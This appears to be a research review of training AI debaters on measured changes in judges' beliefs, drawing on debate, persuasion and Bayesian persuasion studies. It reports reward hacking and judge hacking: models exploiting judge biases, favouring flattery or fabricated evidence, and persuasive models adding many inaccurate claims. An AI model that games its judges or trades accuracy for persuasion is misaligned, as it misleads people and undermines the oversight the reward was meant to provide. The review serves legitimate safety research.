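# Human attitude change as a reward signal for debate training

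## Debate training and propositions without an agreed answer

In debate training, two copies of a language model argue over a question, a judge decides between them, and both copies learn from the decision. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because people can train a model by rating its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. A model that becomes more capable than its raters will eventually produce answers they cannot rate, but an opponent with the same abilities might point out the flaws they miss.

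Most experiments with debate use questions that have a known answer. Much of what people argue about has no known answer, so the judge's verdict is hard to trust as a training signal because nobody can tell when it is wrong. One possible replacement is to reward each debater for attitude change, measured by how far the debate moved a human judge toward its side.

### The game and the hope behind it

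In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the earlier statements could have chosen wrongly because one fact was missing, and the next speaker had a reason to supply it.

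Reinforcement learning can train a model to play this game. The model plays many debates, and each debater receives a numerical reward after each one. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce statements like those that earned high rewards. This doesn't require examples of good arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging. Here, a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

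Debate training depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a lying debater will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will push both copies toward telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Their clearest example is the question of how many prime numbers lie below some enormous bound. Alice states a total that the judge can't check by counting, and must also say how many of those primes fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves is false too. Bob names that half, and Alice has to split it in turn. After enough halvings, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

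Irving and colleagues generalize the point with a result from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can run only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. They offer this as an analogy, since human judges are inconsistent and make mistakes. In their only experiment, which was small, a classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time.

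In the full proposal, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both may defend the same one, so neither has to lie. Later experiments often assigned the answers instead. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), one copy of a model argues for the right answer to a reading-comprehension question and another copy argues for a wrong one. A debate for and against a fixed proposition also requires assigned sides. A model trained this way spends half its practice making the best case it can for a side it would not have chosen.

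### Training a debater and helping a judge

Much research on debate involves no training. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had two instances of GPT-4o debate disputed claims about COVID-19 in front of human judges with strong views on the pandemic, some mainstream and some skeptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterward, but the researchers did not train the debaters.

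The purpose of debate training is to change the model, and the judge's decision is only a means to that. Irving and colleagues note that once training ends, a user can skip the debate and just take the model's opening answer to a question.

A judge who is biased toward confident language will sometimes make a wrong decision when using debate as an aid. In training, the model is rewarded over thousands of debates for finding and exploiting that bias. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measure without serving the intended goal. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviors that judges tend to overrate. Some researchers call exploitation of the judge "judge hacking", a term that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker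 AI Models Do Not* for the exploitation of human biases. The debaters in that study, like those of Rahman and colleagues, were not trained to win debates, so good results from either study don't show how the same judges would fare against models optimized to persuade them.

Experimenters test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI advisor argues to the judge alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using both human and AI advisors and assigning the advisor the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people score a model's outputs and the model learns to score well. If those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. A chatbot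 that tries to change someone's mind on a political issue is in effect a consultant, and large experiments on how AI changes attitudes have used such conversations.

### What an answer key makes possible

Three propositions will serve as examples throughout.

- **The mask claim (factual):** homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks do. Rahman and colleagues give a claim like this as one that can trip up even people who trust masks in general.
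- **The minimum-wage claim (mixed):** the government should raise the minimum wage. Chatbots argued against the minimum wage in one of the experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).
- **The promise claim (normative):** a person should keep a promise even when keeping it means breaking the law. It adapts a conflict of principles from the moral dilemmas in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

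Mathematics is convenient for studying debate training because researchers can check the judge's decisions against known answers. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style problems with reference answers, which they kept out of debate training and used only for monitoring. Training on the answers would have made the judge unnecessary. In a comparison run without a critic, the model's reward rose while the share of correct solutions fell and the judge's decisions became less accurate. A critic delayed this decline. The reward hacking was visible because the experiment tracked accuracy separately from reward.

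A second curve is still available for the mask claim because the claim has an answer, even though it divides the public. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles.

Some parts of the minimum-wage claim have answers. Economists can estimate how many jobs a given increase would eliminate, and can later compare the estimate with what happened. But two people who accept the same estimate may still disagree about whether higher pay for most low-wage workers is worth lost jobs for a few. A fact-checker could therefore catch a debater inventing an employment figure, but could not mark the judge's final position right or wrong.

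People can agree on every fact behind the promise claim (what the promise was, which law, who gets hurt) and still disagree about the claim itself. Carro and colleagues, who ran debates on moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions in 2025, point out that the truth in such cases is hidden from the debaters as well as from the judge, and that judge accuracy cannot be computed. Lying also has to be defined differently. When one answer is correct, experimenters can treat defending the other as lying. Without a correct answer, a debater can lie about the conclusion only by defending something it does not believe. The researchers therefore first had to establish what each model believed, by putting the same dilemma to it five times and then again in different words. They discarded every scenario in which any model was inconsistent under rewording, which left 145 of the 300 scenarios.

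A contested proposition is a claim on which informed people disagree and which has no accepted answer to score against. The minimum-wage and promise claims are contested in this sense; the mask claim is included for comparison. Without an accepted answer, researchers cannot check the judge from outside, and the judge may have nothing firm to check at the end of the debate. The argument about primes narrows to a single number that anyone can test, whereas an argument about promises and laws narrows to something like "which matters more here?", which only the judge's opinion can settle. Irving and colleagues wrote that a reader could believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. Yet Kenton and colleagues count value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks for which methods like debate are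 most needed, because no labels exist.

### Attitude, belief and verdict

"Changing the judge's mind" can mean three different things, and experiments measure them differently.

An attitude is a degree of agreement, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with three statements about a political issue before and after talking with an AI system. They report the effect as the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The control group is needed because ratings vary a little whenever people answer the same question twice. A training reward would need a number for each individual debate, so this variation could not be averaged out.

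Michael and colleagues had judges state their belief, as a probability that a claim was true, before reading any argument, revise it after each round and submit a final figure. The questions were about science-fiction stories the judges had not read, so in 91% of the debates the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. Few people would start that close to 50% on a question about the minimum wage.

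In the COVID-19 study, judges marked each claim true or false before and after the debate and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Carro and colleagues did much the same in 2026 with pairs of rival statements about little-known technologies. These confidence ratings can't be read directly as degrees of belief. On Carro and colleagues' scale, 0 means "not at all confident," which for a choice between two statements amounts to a belief of about 50%. A verdict can also be a choice between the debaters. In one instruction that Irving and colleagues suggest for judges, the winner "is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A judge can follow this instruction and pick the better debater without changing their opinion of the claim.

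The three measures can easily differ on contested propositions. Someone whose agreement with raising the minimum wage goes from 30 to 45 has changed attitude noticeably but would still vote against it. The same person might now think heavy job losses less likely (a belief) while caring as much as ever about any jobs lost. A judge can naturally rate their agreement with the promise claim, but assigning a 70% probability to the claim that one ought to keep the promise makes sense only if the judge thinks there is a fact to be unsure about. For claims like this, the agreement rating has to substitute for a measure of belief.

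### The case for rewarding a changed mind

The first attraction of attitude change as a reward is that researchers already know how to measure it. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured it on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 of the study's conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, and used it to pick the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn.

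None of this required anyone to decide which side of an issue was right. That could appeal to a developer who wants a model to argue well about the minimum wage without writing a position on it into the training data. The signal comes from the people the arguments address, so no panel of experts has to rule on the question first. It is also more detailed than a verdict. A win-or-lose reward gives nothing to a debater who moves a firmly opposed judge halfway, and it may give full reward to one whose judge agreed from the start. Irving and colleagues had already considered graded scores, and suggested asking the judge's opinion partway through, though only to see whether a debate was settling down.

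*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid people according to how persuasive they were. For each conversation, championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to an AI system. Debaters averaged about £8.50.

Models are now also trained on changes in a listener's beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model playing a prosecutor for the change in a juror's stated probability of conviction. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuader after every turn for the latest change in the listener's state of belief. Both are consultancies, with no opposing debater. Their rewards can be measured without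 an answer key, but the listener in each is a language model rather than a person.

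## Belief shift as a reward: definitions and incentives

A judge gives their belief as a number before and after the debate, and the developer has to turn the two numbers into one reward. Some of the obvious formulas would train a debater to agree with the judge and others to disagree, even though the formulas look alike.

### Five ways to score a change of belief

Let b₀ stand for the judge's belief in a proposition P before the debate and b₁ for the belief afterward, each between 0 and 1. Agreement ratings out of 100 fit the same scale after division by 100. A debater arguing for P could receive:

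- the final belief, b₁
- the signed shift, b₁ − b₀, which is negative if the judge moves away from the debater's side
- the absolute shift, which is the size of the change whatever its direction
- the shift in log-odds, which is the logarithm of b₁/(1 − b₁) minus the logarithm of b₀/(1 − b₀)
- a flip bonus, which is 1 if the judge crosses 0.5 to the debater's side and 0 otherwise

For a debater arguing against P, 1 − b replaces b throughout.

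The signed shift is the simplest belief-shift reward, and it extends easily to two debaters. If Alice argues for P and Bob argues against it, Alice receives b₁ − b₀ and Bob receives b₀ − b₁. The rewards sum to zero, as in the original game. If each debater is instead rewarded with the judge's final belief in their side, the rewards sum to 1, like the vote shares that Kenton and colleagues used, and the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. The log-odds shift is also zero-sum, and so is the flip bonus if the debater whose side the judge leaves loses a point.

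With the absolute shift, Alice and Bob would receive the same reward, so if Alice were succeeding, Bob could raise his own reward by arguing badly. A belief-shift reward also needs debaters on opposite sides. Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to defend the same answer in the original game, but with a belief-shift reward, two debaters who argued for P would both earn b₁ − b₀, and neither would gain by pointing out the other's mistakes.

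### When the starting belief matters

Rewarding a debater for signed shift favors the same strategies as rewarding her for the judge's final belief. Suppose a developer assigns Alice to argue for P before a judge whose belief in P starts at 0.4. One way of arguing would bring the judge to 0.6 on average, and another would bring the judge to 0.7. The second is better by 0.1 whether the developer scores final belief (0.7 against 0.6) or signed shift (0.3 against 0.2). The judge states the starting belief, b₀, before Alice speaks, so she can't change it. Her expected reward for signed shift is E[b₁] − b₀, where b₁ is the final belief and E is the average over the ways the debate could go, so the strategy that maximizes E[b₁] also maximizes this reward. The same is true across many judges, as long as Alice doesn't choose among them.

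Subtracting the starting belief can still make training steadier, because it removes some of the luck of drawing a friendly or hostile judge. It made no difference in the courtroom experiment of Wei and colleagues, where the simulated juror began at a fixed 0.5 or 0.1. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a constant subtracted from every score cancels out.

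The starting belief does matter when a debater picks its own side. For example, a judge's belief in the minimum-wage claim might start at 0.8, and a debater might be able to raise it to 0.9 by arguing for the claim or lower it to 0.5 by arguing against it.

| Reward | Arguing for (0.8 to 0.9) | Arguing against (0.8 to 0.5) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief | 0.90 | 0.50 | Agree with the judge |
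| Signed shift | 0.10 | 0.30 | Oppose the judge |
| Absolute shift | 0.10 | 0.30 | Oppose the judge |
| Log-odds shift | 0.81 | 1.39 | Oppose the judge |
| Flip bonus | 0 | 0 | Neither, though 0.49 would have earned the full bonus |

If final belief were the reward, a debater that agreed with this judge would earn 0.8 without changing the judge's belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used language models with assigned prior opinions as judges. Their verdicts matched those opinions 77.7% of the time on average in consultancy, and more often in debate, so a debater that learned the judge's opinion and defended it would usually have won.

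Rewarding signed shift gives the debater the opposite incentive, because this judge's belief in the claim can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. Rewarding opposition can make judges less accurate. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone AI advisor argued against what they initially believed. An advisor that could choose its side and was rewarded for signed shift would have had a reason to argue against those judges' initial beliefs.

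Assigning sides at random removes this incentive only if the debater has no other way to influence the starting point. A model could still influence it by choosing its topics, choosing its judges or saying something before the first rating.

### Log-odds and near-certainty

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if P were true than if P were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence produces the same log-odds shift whatever the judge's initial belief. This makes the shift an attractive measure of how much evidence a debater supplied.

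Rewarding the change in a judge's log-odds makes near-certainty very valuable. Moving a judge from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.41. Moving one from 0.95 to 0.99 earns 1.65, about four times as much, even though the belief changes by less than half as much. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 earns another 2.31. If the judge reports complete certainty, the reward is infinite, so the developer would have to impose a cap. People seldom distinguish carefully between 99% and 99.9% when asked how sure they are, so the largest rewards would depend on the least reliable answers.

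### What a judge who discounts correctly would do

Nobody can predictably move a fully rational judge in a chosen direction. Let t be a possible transcript of the debate. After reading it, the judge should believe P with probability Pr(P | t), the probability of P given that transcript. Before the debate, the judge can average this over all the possible transcripts, weighting each by its probability:

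E[b₁] = Σ Pr(t) × Pr(P | t) = Σ Pr(P and t) = Pr(P) = b₀

A judge's belief before the debate equals the average of the beliefs they might hold after it, because a judge who expected the debate to make them more convinced would already have a reason to be more convinced before it began.

This result holds even if the debater is biased, provided the judge allows for the bias. Suppose a judge initially gives P a probability of 0.8 and knows that the debater must argue for P. The judge also knows that such a debater finds striking evidence 90% of the time if P is true and 40% of the time if P is false. The debater will therefore produce striking evidence 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). If it does, the judge should raise the probability of P to 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 / 0.8). If not, the judge should lower it to 0.4. The expected final probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as the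 initial one.

A more trusting judge's belief might rise to 0.9 on hearing the evidence but stay at 0.8 after a weak case. The judge's average belief after a debate is then 0.88, so the debater gains an average of 0.08 per debate because the judge ignores what a weak case implies. If judges discount correctly, the signed shift they expect from any strategy is zero, and training has no consistent direction to follow. If a debater's average shift stays well above zero, either its judges are failing to discount or their initial beliefs were wrong.

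The signed shift looks most promising when the judge starts with a wrong belief. In the example, the average of 0.8 covers both the case where P is true and the case where it is false. The careful judge ends at 0.85 on average if P is true and at 0.60 if it is false, so a debater that knew the answer would do better arguing for the truth. This is a good reason to use the signed shift on claims like the mask claim, though developers could use the answer key there anyway.

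For the promise claim, it's less clear what the judge is uncertain about. One option is to treat the judge's own opinion after full reflection as the unknown. By the same rule, a judge should then not expect a debate to change that opinion in any particular direction. But nobody can observe the fully reflective opinion, so nobody can tell whether a particular shift brought the judge closer to it.

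### People who move toward whichever side the AI takes

Actual listeners are far from this benchmark. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models argued for stances fixed in advance on a politically balanced set of issues. Two versions of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 and 11.8 percentage points toward the assigned stance, compared with the control group. If listeners had correctly anticipated how good a case an AI can make for almost anything, weak cases would have moved them away from the assigned stance about as much as strong cases moved them toward it, and the average shift would have been near zero.

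One explanation is that people don't discount one-sided evidence enough. They treat facts supporting one side as a random sample of all the relevant facts. If so, the reward measures a weakness in the judge, and training would teach debaters to exploit it.

The other explanation is that people lacked information. Few voters have read much about the minimum wage, and someone who learns several true and relevant things about it should change their mind somewhat. The study's most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This fits both explanations, because a listener who isn't skeptical enough would find a one-sided selection of facts hardest to resist.

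Both explanations can be partly right, and a shift of 10 points is consistent with either, but they predict different results in other experiments. If people mainly fail to discount the AI's arguments, telling them that it would have argued the other side just as readily should shrink the effect. If they mainly lacked information, people who hear both cases should end up with roughly the same view whichever case comes first, and should keep that view as they learn more. A person who hears only one side can become better informed and still end up further from the view they would hold after hearing both.

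### Persuading a rational judge

Even a perfectly rational judge can be manipulated to some extent if the reward depends on a decision instead of a belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is the standard treatment, and studies a sender who decides what evidence to gather to influence a receiver. The sender cannot hide or lie about what the investigation finds, and the receiver knows how the sender designed it.

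In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction. Both the prosecutor and the judge think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 50%. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then incriminates a guilty defendant in 30% of all cases and an innocent one in another 30%, so after an incriminating result the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

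The judge's average belief is still 0.3, since it is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The prosecutor gains because the payoff jumps at 0.5, where the judge convicts. A fall from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

A flip bonus creates the same jump. It would reward a debater for bringing as many judges as possible just past the midpoint and giving up on those too far away to reach it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the sender's best strategy depends on the shape of the payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. When the payoff is a straight line, as it is for signed shift, all strategies do equally well. The sender should reveal everything when the payoff curves upward, so that the gains from spreading the receiver's beliefs apart outweigh the losses, and nothing when it curves downward.

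If the reward is the absolute shift in belief, a lone advisor facing a rational judge would do best by telling the judge everything, because the payoff is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the judge's starting belief. For a judge who starts at 0.8, full disclosure would raise the belief to 1 in 80% of cases and lower it to 0 in the other 20%, for an average absolute shift of 0.32. This result depends on the advisor being unable to lie. An advisor that could fabricate evidence might move the same judge to 0 every time and earn 0.8.

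The log-odds reward encourages gambling. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, and the debater can arrange its evidence so that the judge has a one-in-five chance of reaching 0.99 and otherwise falls to about 0.38. The average belief is still 0.5, but the average log-odds shift is 0.52, which is more than the debater would earn by bringing the judge to 0.6 every time.

### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

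Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, applied this theory in a training experiment. They took claims from existing collections of human arguments, including debate.org and a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. One language model, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, which chose among seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support." The sender's reward was a signed shift, calculated as the value of the receiver's final position minus the value expected from the receiver's prior belief. The value rose with support for the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

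Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples. With the receiver used in training, its average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. With a different receiver, Mistral-7B, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. They take this as a sign that the sender had learned more than how to exploit one model.

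A single message from the untrained sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points on average and the original receiver by almost nothing (−0.01). Changing the receiver made far more difference than training the sender. If a rational receiver's position tracked its belief, the average gain would be about zero for any sender. Much of the reward therefore probably came from the receivers' failure to discount the sender's messages, a failure that different language models can share. Cheng and You acknowledge that these models are not perfectly rational receivers.

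They also recruited 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and these reviewers generally found that the receiver had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Nobody measured whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own opinions.

### Debates decided by audience swing

Some public debate series have long used the signed shift to choose a winner. The American series Intelligence Squared U.S., now called Open to Debate, asks its audience to vote for, against or undecided before and after each event, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. According to an analysis of 119 debates published by Open to Debate, the average swing toward the winner was 10.3 points among people who had taken a side. IBM used the same measure for its AI system Project Debater, which lost a 2019 debate on preschool subsidies to the champion debater Harish Natarajan, as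 The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reported.

The economist Alex Tabarrok compared such votes with the rational benchmark in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). If the teams are evenly matched on average, an audience that starts 30% in favor should finish at 30% on average. Instead, the side with less support tended to gain. Robin Hanson, another economist, plotted 27 debates in Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate* and found that the initially less popular side almost always gained. He concluded that anyone whose side is currently favored should avoid debating. Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate under the rule, wrote on Econlib (2020) that someone defending a position nobody holds at the start cannot lose.

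The Open to Debate analysis found this advantage mainly on science and technology topics. On politics and economics, a popular position was as likely to gain support as an unpopular one. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates from the same series, found that the side opposing the motion won six of the seven in which at least 60% of the audience began in favor. It found no obvious bias when initial support was between 20% and 50%, and judged the rule reasonably fair in practice. The bias would matter more in training, because a debater able to choose its side could seek out the lopsided cases that debate organizers rarely encounter.

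The simplest explanation for the underdog's advantage is that the majority has more supporters to lose. If an audience of 100 splits 70 to 30 and a tenth of each camp changes sides, seven people leave the majority and three join it, so the minority gains four points and wins. In a 2018 debate on safe spaces covered by *Winning a Debate*, the side supporting the motion converted 44% of its opponents and lost 26% of its own supporters to them. It also won over more of the undecided than its opponents did. It still lost under the rule because it had started with 57% of the vote and its opponents with 25%.

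Judges who forget their earlier reasons would produce a similar pattern. The economist David Grether's model of imperfect updating adds two exponents to the rational formula, one for the weight of the new evidence and one for the weight of the prior belief. Both equal 1 for a rational judge. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to predict how judges with exponents drawn from the range 0.5 to 1.5 would update. If a judge starts at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and has an exponent of 0.5 on the prior, a debate containing no useful evidence will move the judge to odds of 2 to 1, or about 0.67. The debater opposing the judge's initial view then receives a reward of 0.13 without having offered any useful evidence. Hanson similarly guessed that giving each side half the time makes the two seem closer to equally plausible.

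Tabarrok suspected that many voters were lying, because many people called themselves undecided on questions such as whether it is wrong to pay for sex and then made up their minds the same evening. The rule gives them a reason to lie, since a supporter who first votes "undecided" or "against" and then votes honestly counts as a convert. Gene Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum, a New York debate series, describes this tactic in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Before one debate, one side urged readers of its newsletter to use it. That side won by 2.43 points, though Epstein had no evidence that the newsletter affected the result. He treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates had margins that small.

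A judge in debate training could misreport their beliefs to help the side they favor. If the developer assigns the sides, a misreported starting belief does little harm, because it changes the reward by the same amount however the debater argues. A misreported final belief does more harm, and subtracting a starting belief cannot correct it.

Some evidence suggests that audience swings reflect the quality of the arguments. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) analyzed 118 Intelligence Squared debates and found that the strength of the topics each side raised, together with its style, helped predict the winner. But Caplan thought the most effective arguments were those the audience had rarely heard, could grasp at once and found superficially appealing. An argument everyone already knows has already influenced the first vote, so it adds nothing to the swing, however good it is.

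Project Debater's audiences also said which side had done more to enrich their knowledge. Noam Slonim, one of the system's creators, told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that it scored significantly higher than its human opponents on this measure in almost all its debates, although it was still somewhat inferior to expert debaters overall. People can evidently learn more from one speaker and still move toward the other speaker's position.

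### How close existing experiments come

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters on the measured change in human judges' beliefs in a two-sided debate. Researchers have tried most parts of this setup separately.

| Work | Opposing debater? | Source of the signal | Use of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Human attitude change | Selecting training examples and replies |
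| Cheng and You | No | Simulated receiver's position | Reinforcement learning |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Simulated juror's belief | Reinforcement learning |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | A weaker model's verdict | Reinforcement learning |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Human judgments before and after | Evaluation only |

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to training on human attitude change. They used a reward model to choose among candidate replies, and also trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Choosing replies with the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points, while imitation increased it by 0.26, which was not statistically significant. A reward model fitted to one-sided conversations might predict persuasion poorly when an opponent responds.

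Human judges are expensive and hard to use with GRPO, which needs several attempts from the same starting point. A person who has heard one debate on the minimum wage can't return to their earlier opinion to hear seven more versions. Developers can reset a simulated judge as often as they like, and they don't even have to ask for its opinion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* infers the listener's state from the probabilities the listener assigns to possible answers after each turn.

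The starting beliefs of simulated judges are artificial too. Carro and colleagues gave some of their judge models an opinion in the prompt and told them to take it into account. Wei and colleagues set their stubborn juror's initial belief at 0.1, and the trained persuaders raised it by 0.86 on average. If 0.1 had been a realistic estimate across many cases, a juror that finished near 0.96 on average would have made serious errors. Because the 0.1 was assigned, it's hard to say how much of the shift was error and how much was the juror correcting its starting belief to fit the evidence.

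Language models don't yet reproduce human belief changes well. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, then read three messages from their peers. The researchers gave language models each participant's initial view, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality, and compared the simulated changes in view with the real ones. Participants moved only slightly, toward more balanced positions on average. The models struggled to match these changes even though the task was simple and had no debaters trying to win.

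## Information density and its cost in accuracy

A debater rewarded for shifting beliefs will learn to do more of whatever shifts them. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, the best predictor of attitude change was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made. Models that made more claims changed more minds, but a smaller share of their claims was true.

### What the experiments varied

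Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. In most cases, the participant discussed a political issue by text with one of 19 language models. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, or present facts and evidence. Models told to use facts shifted people's attitudes by 10.6 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views were both less persuasive than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener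 added less than one percentage point.

### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

The part of the study closest to a belief-shift reward was a reward model, fine-tuned from GPT-4o, that picked replies by their predicted effect on the listener. At each turn it scored 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one.

On two of Meta's open Llama models, this selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, it added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, with no gain in the second experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

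Reinforcement learning could probably achieve more than selection, because it would change what the persuading model writes. Selection can only pick the best of what the model already tends to write. All the candidates also followed the same instruction, so the reward model couldn't replace a story with a list of statistics unless the persuading model happened to write such a list.

### More claims, more persuasion

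The researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o extract the fact-checkable claims from every message. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. The correlation between claim count and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few instructions, the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the study, claim count explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and among commercial models it explained 75%. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced claim count with listeners' ratings of how much they had learned.

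However, the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone and the way it organizes an argument. The reward model's results suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. Selecting replies with the reward model raised the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. The researchers did not identify which features of the chosen replies produced the rest. A belief-shift reward would therefore probably favor density along with other features that a fact-checker wouldn't count.

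### What happened to accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated all 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The share was much lower when models argued with as many facts as they could. The table shows results from the third experiment. In each cell, the first figure is the average under the other seven instructions, and the second is the average under the instruction to use facts.

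| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Models that added more claims lost more accuracy. Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how many of the added claims were wrong. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims to about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate, so nearly half of the claims it added were wrong. For Grok-3, it was closer to three-quarters. Grok-3 also made the most claims of the four models but wasn't the most persuasive, so the number of claims alone doesn't determine persuasiveness.

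Other ways of making models more persuasive also reduced accuracy. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but it had no clear effect on persuasion.

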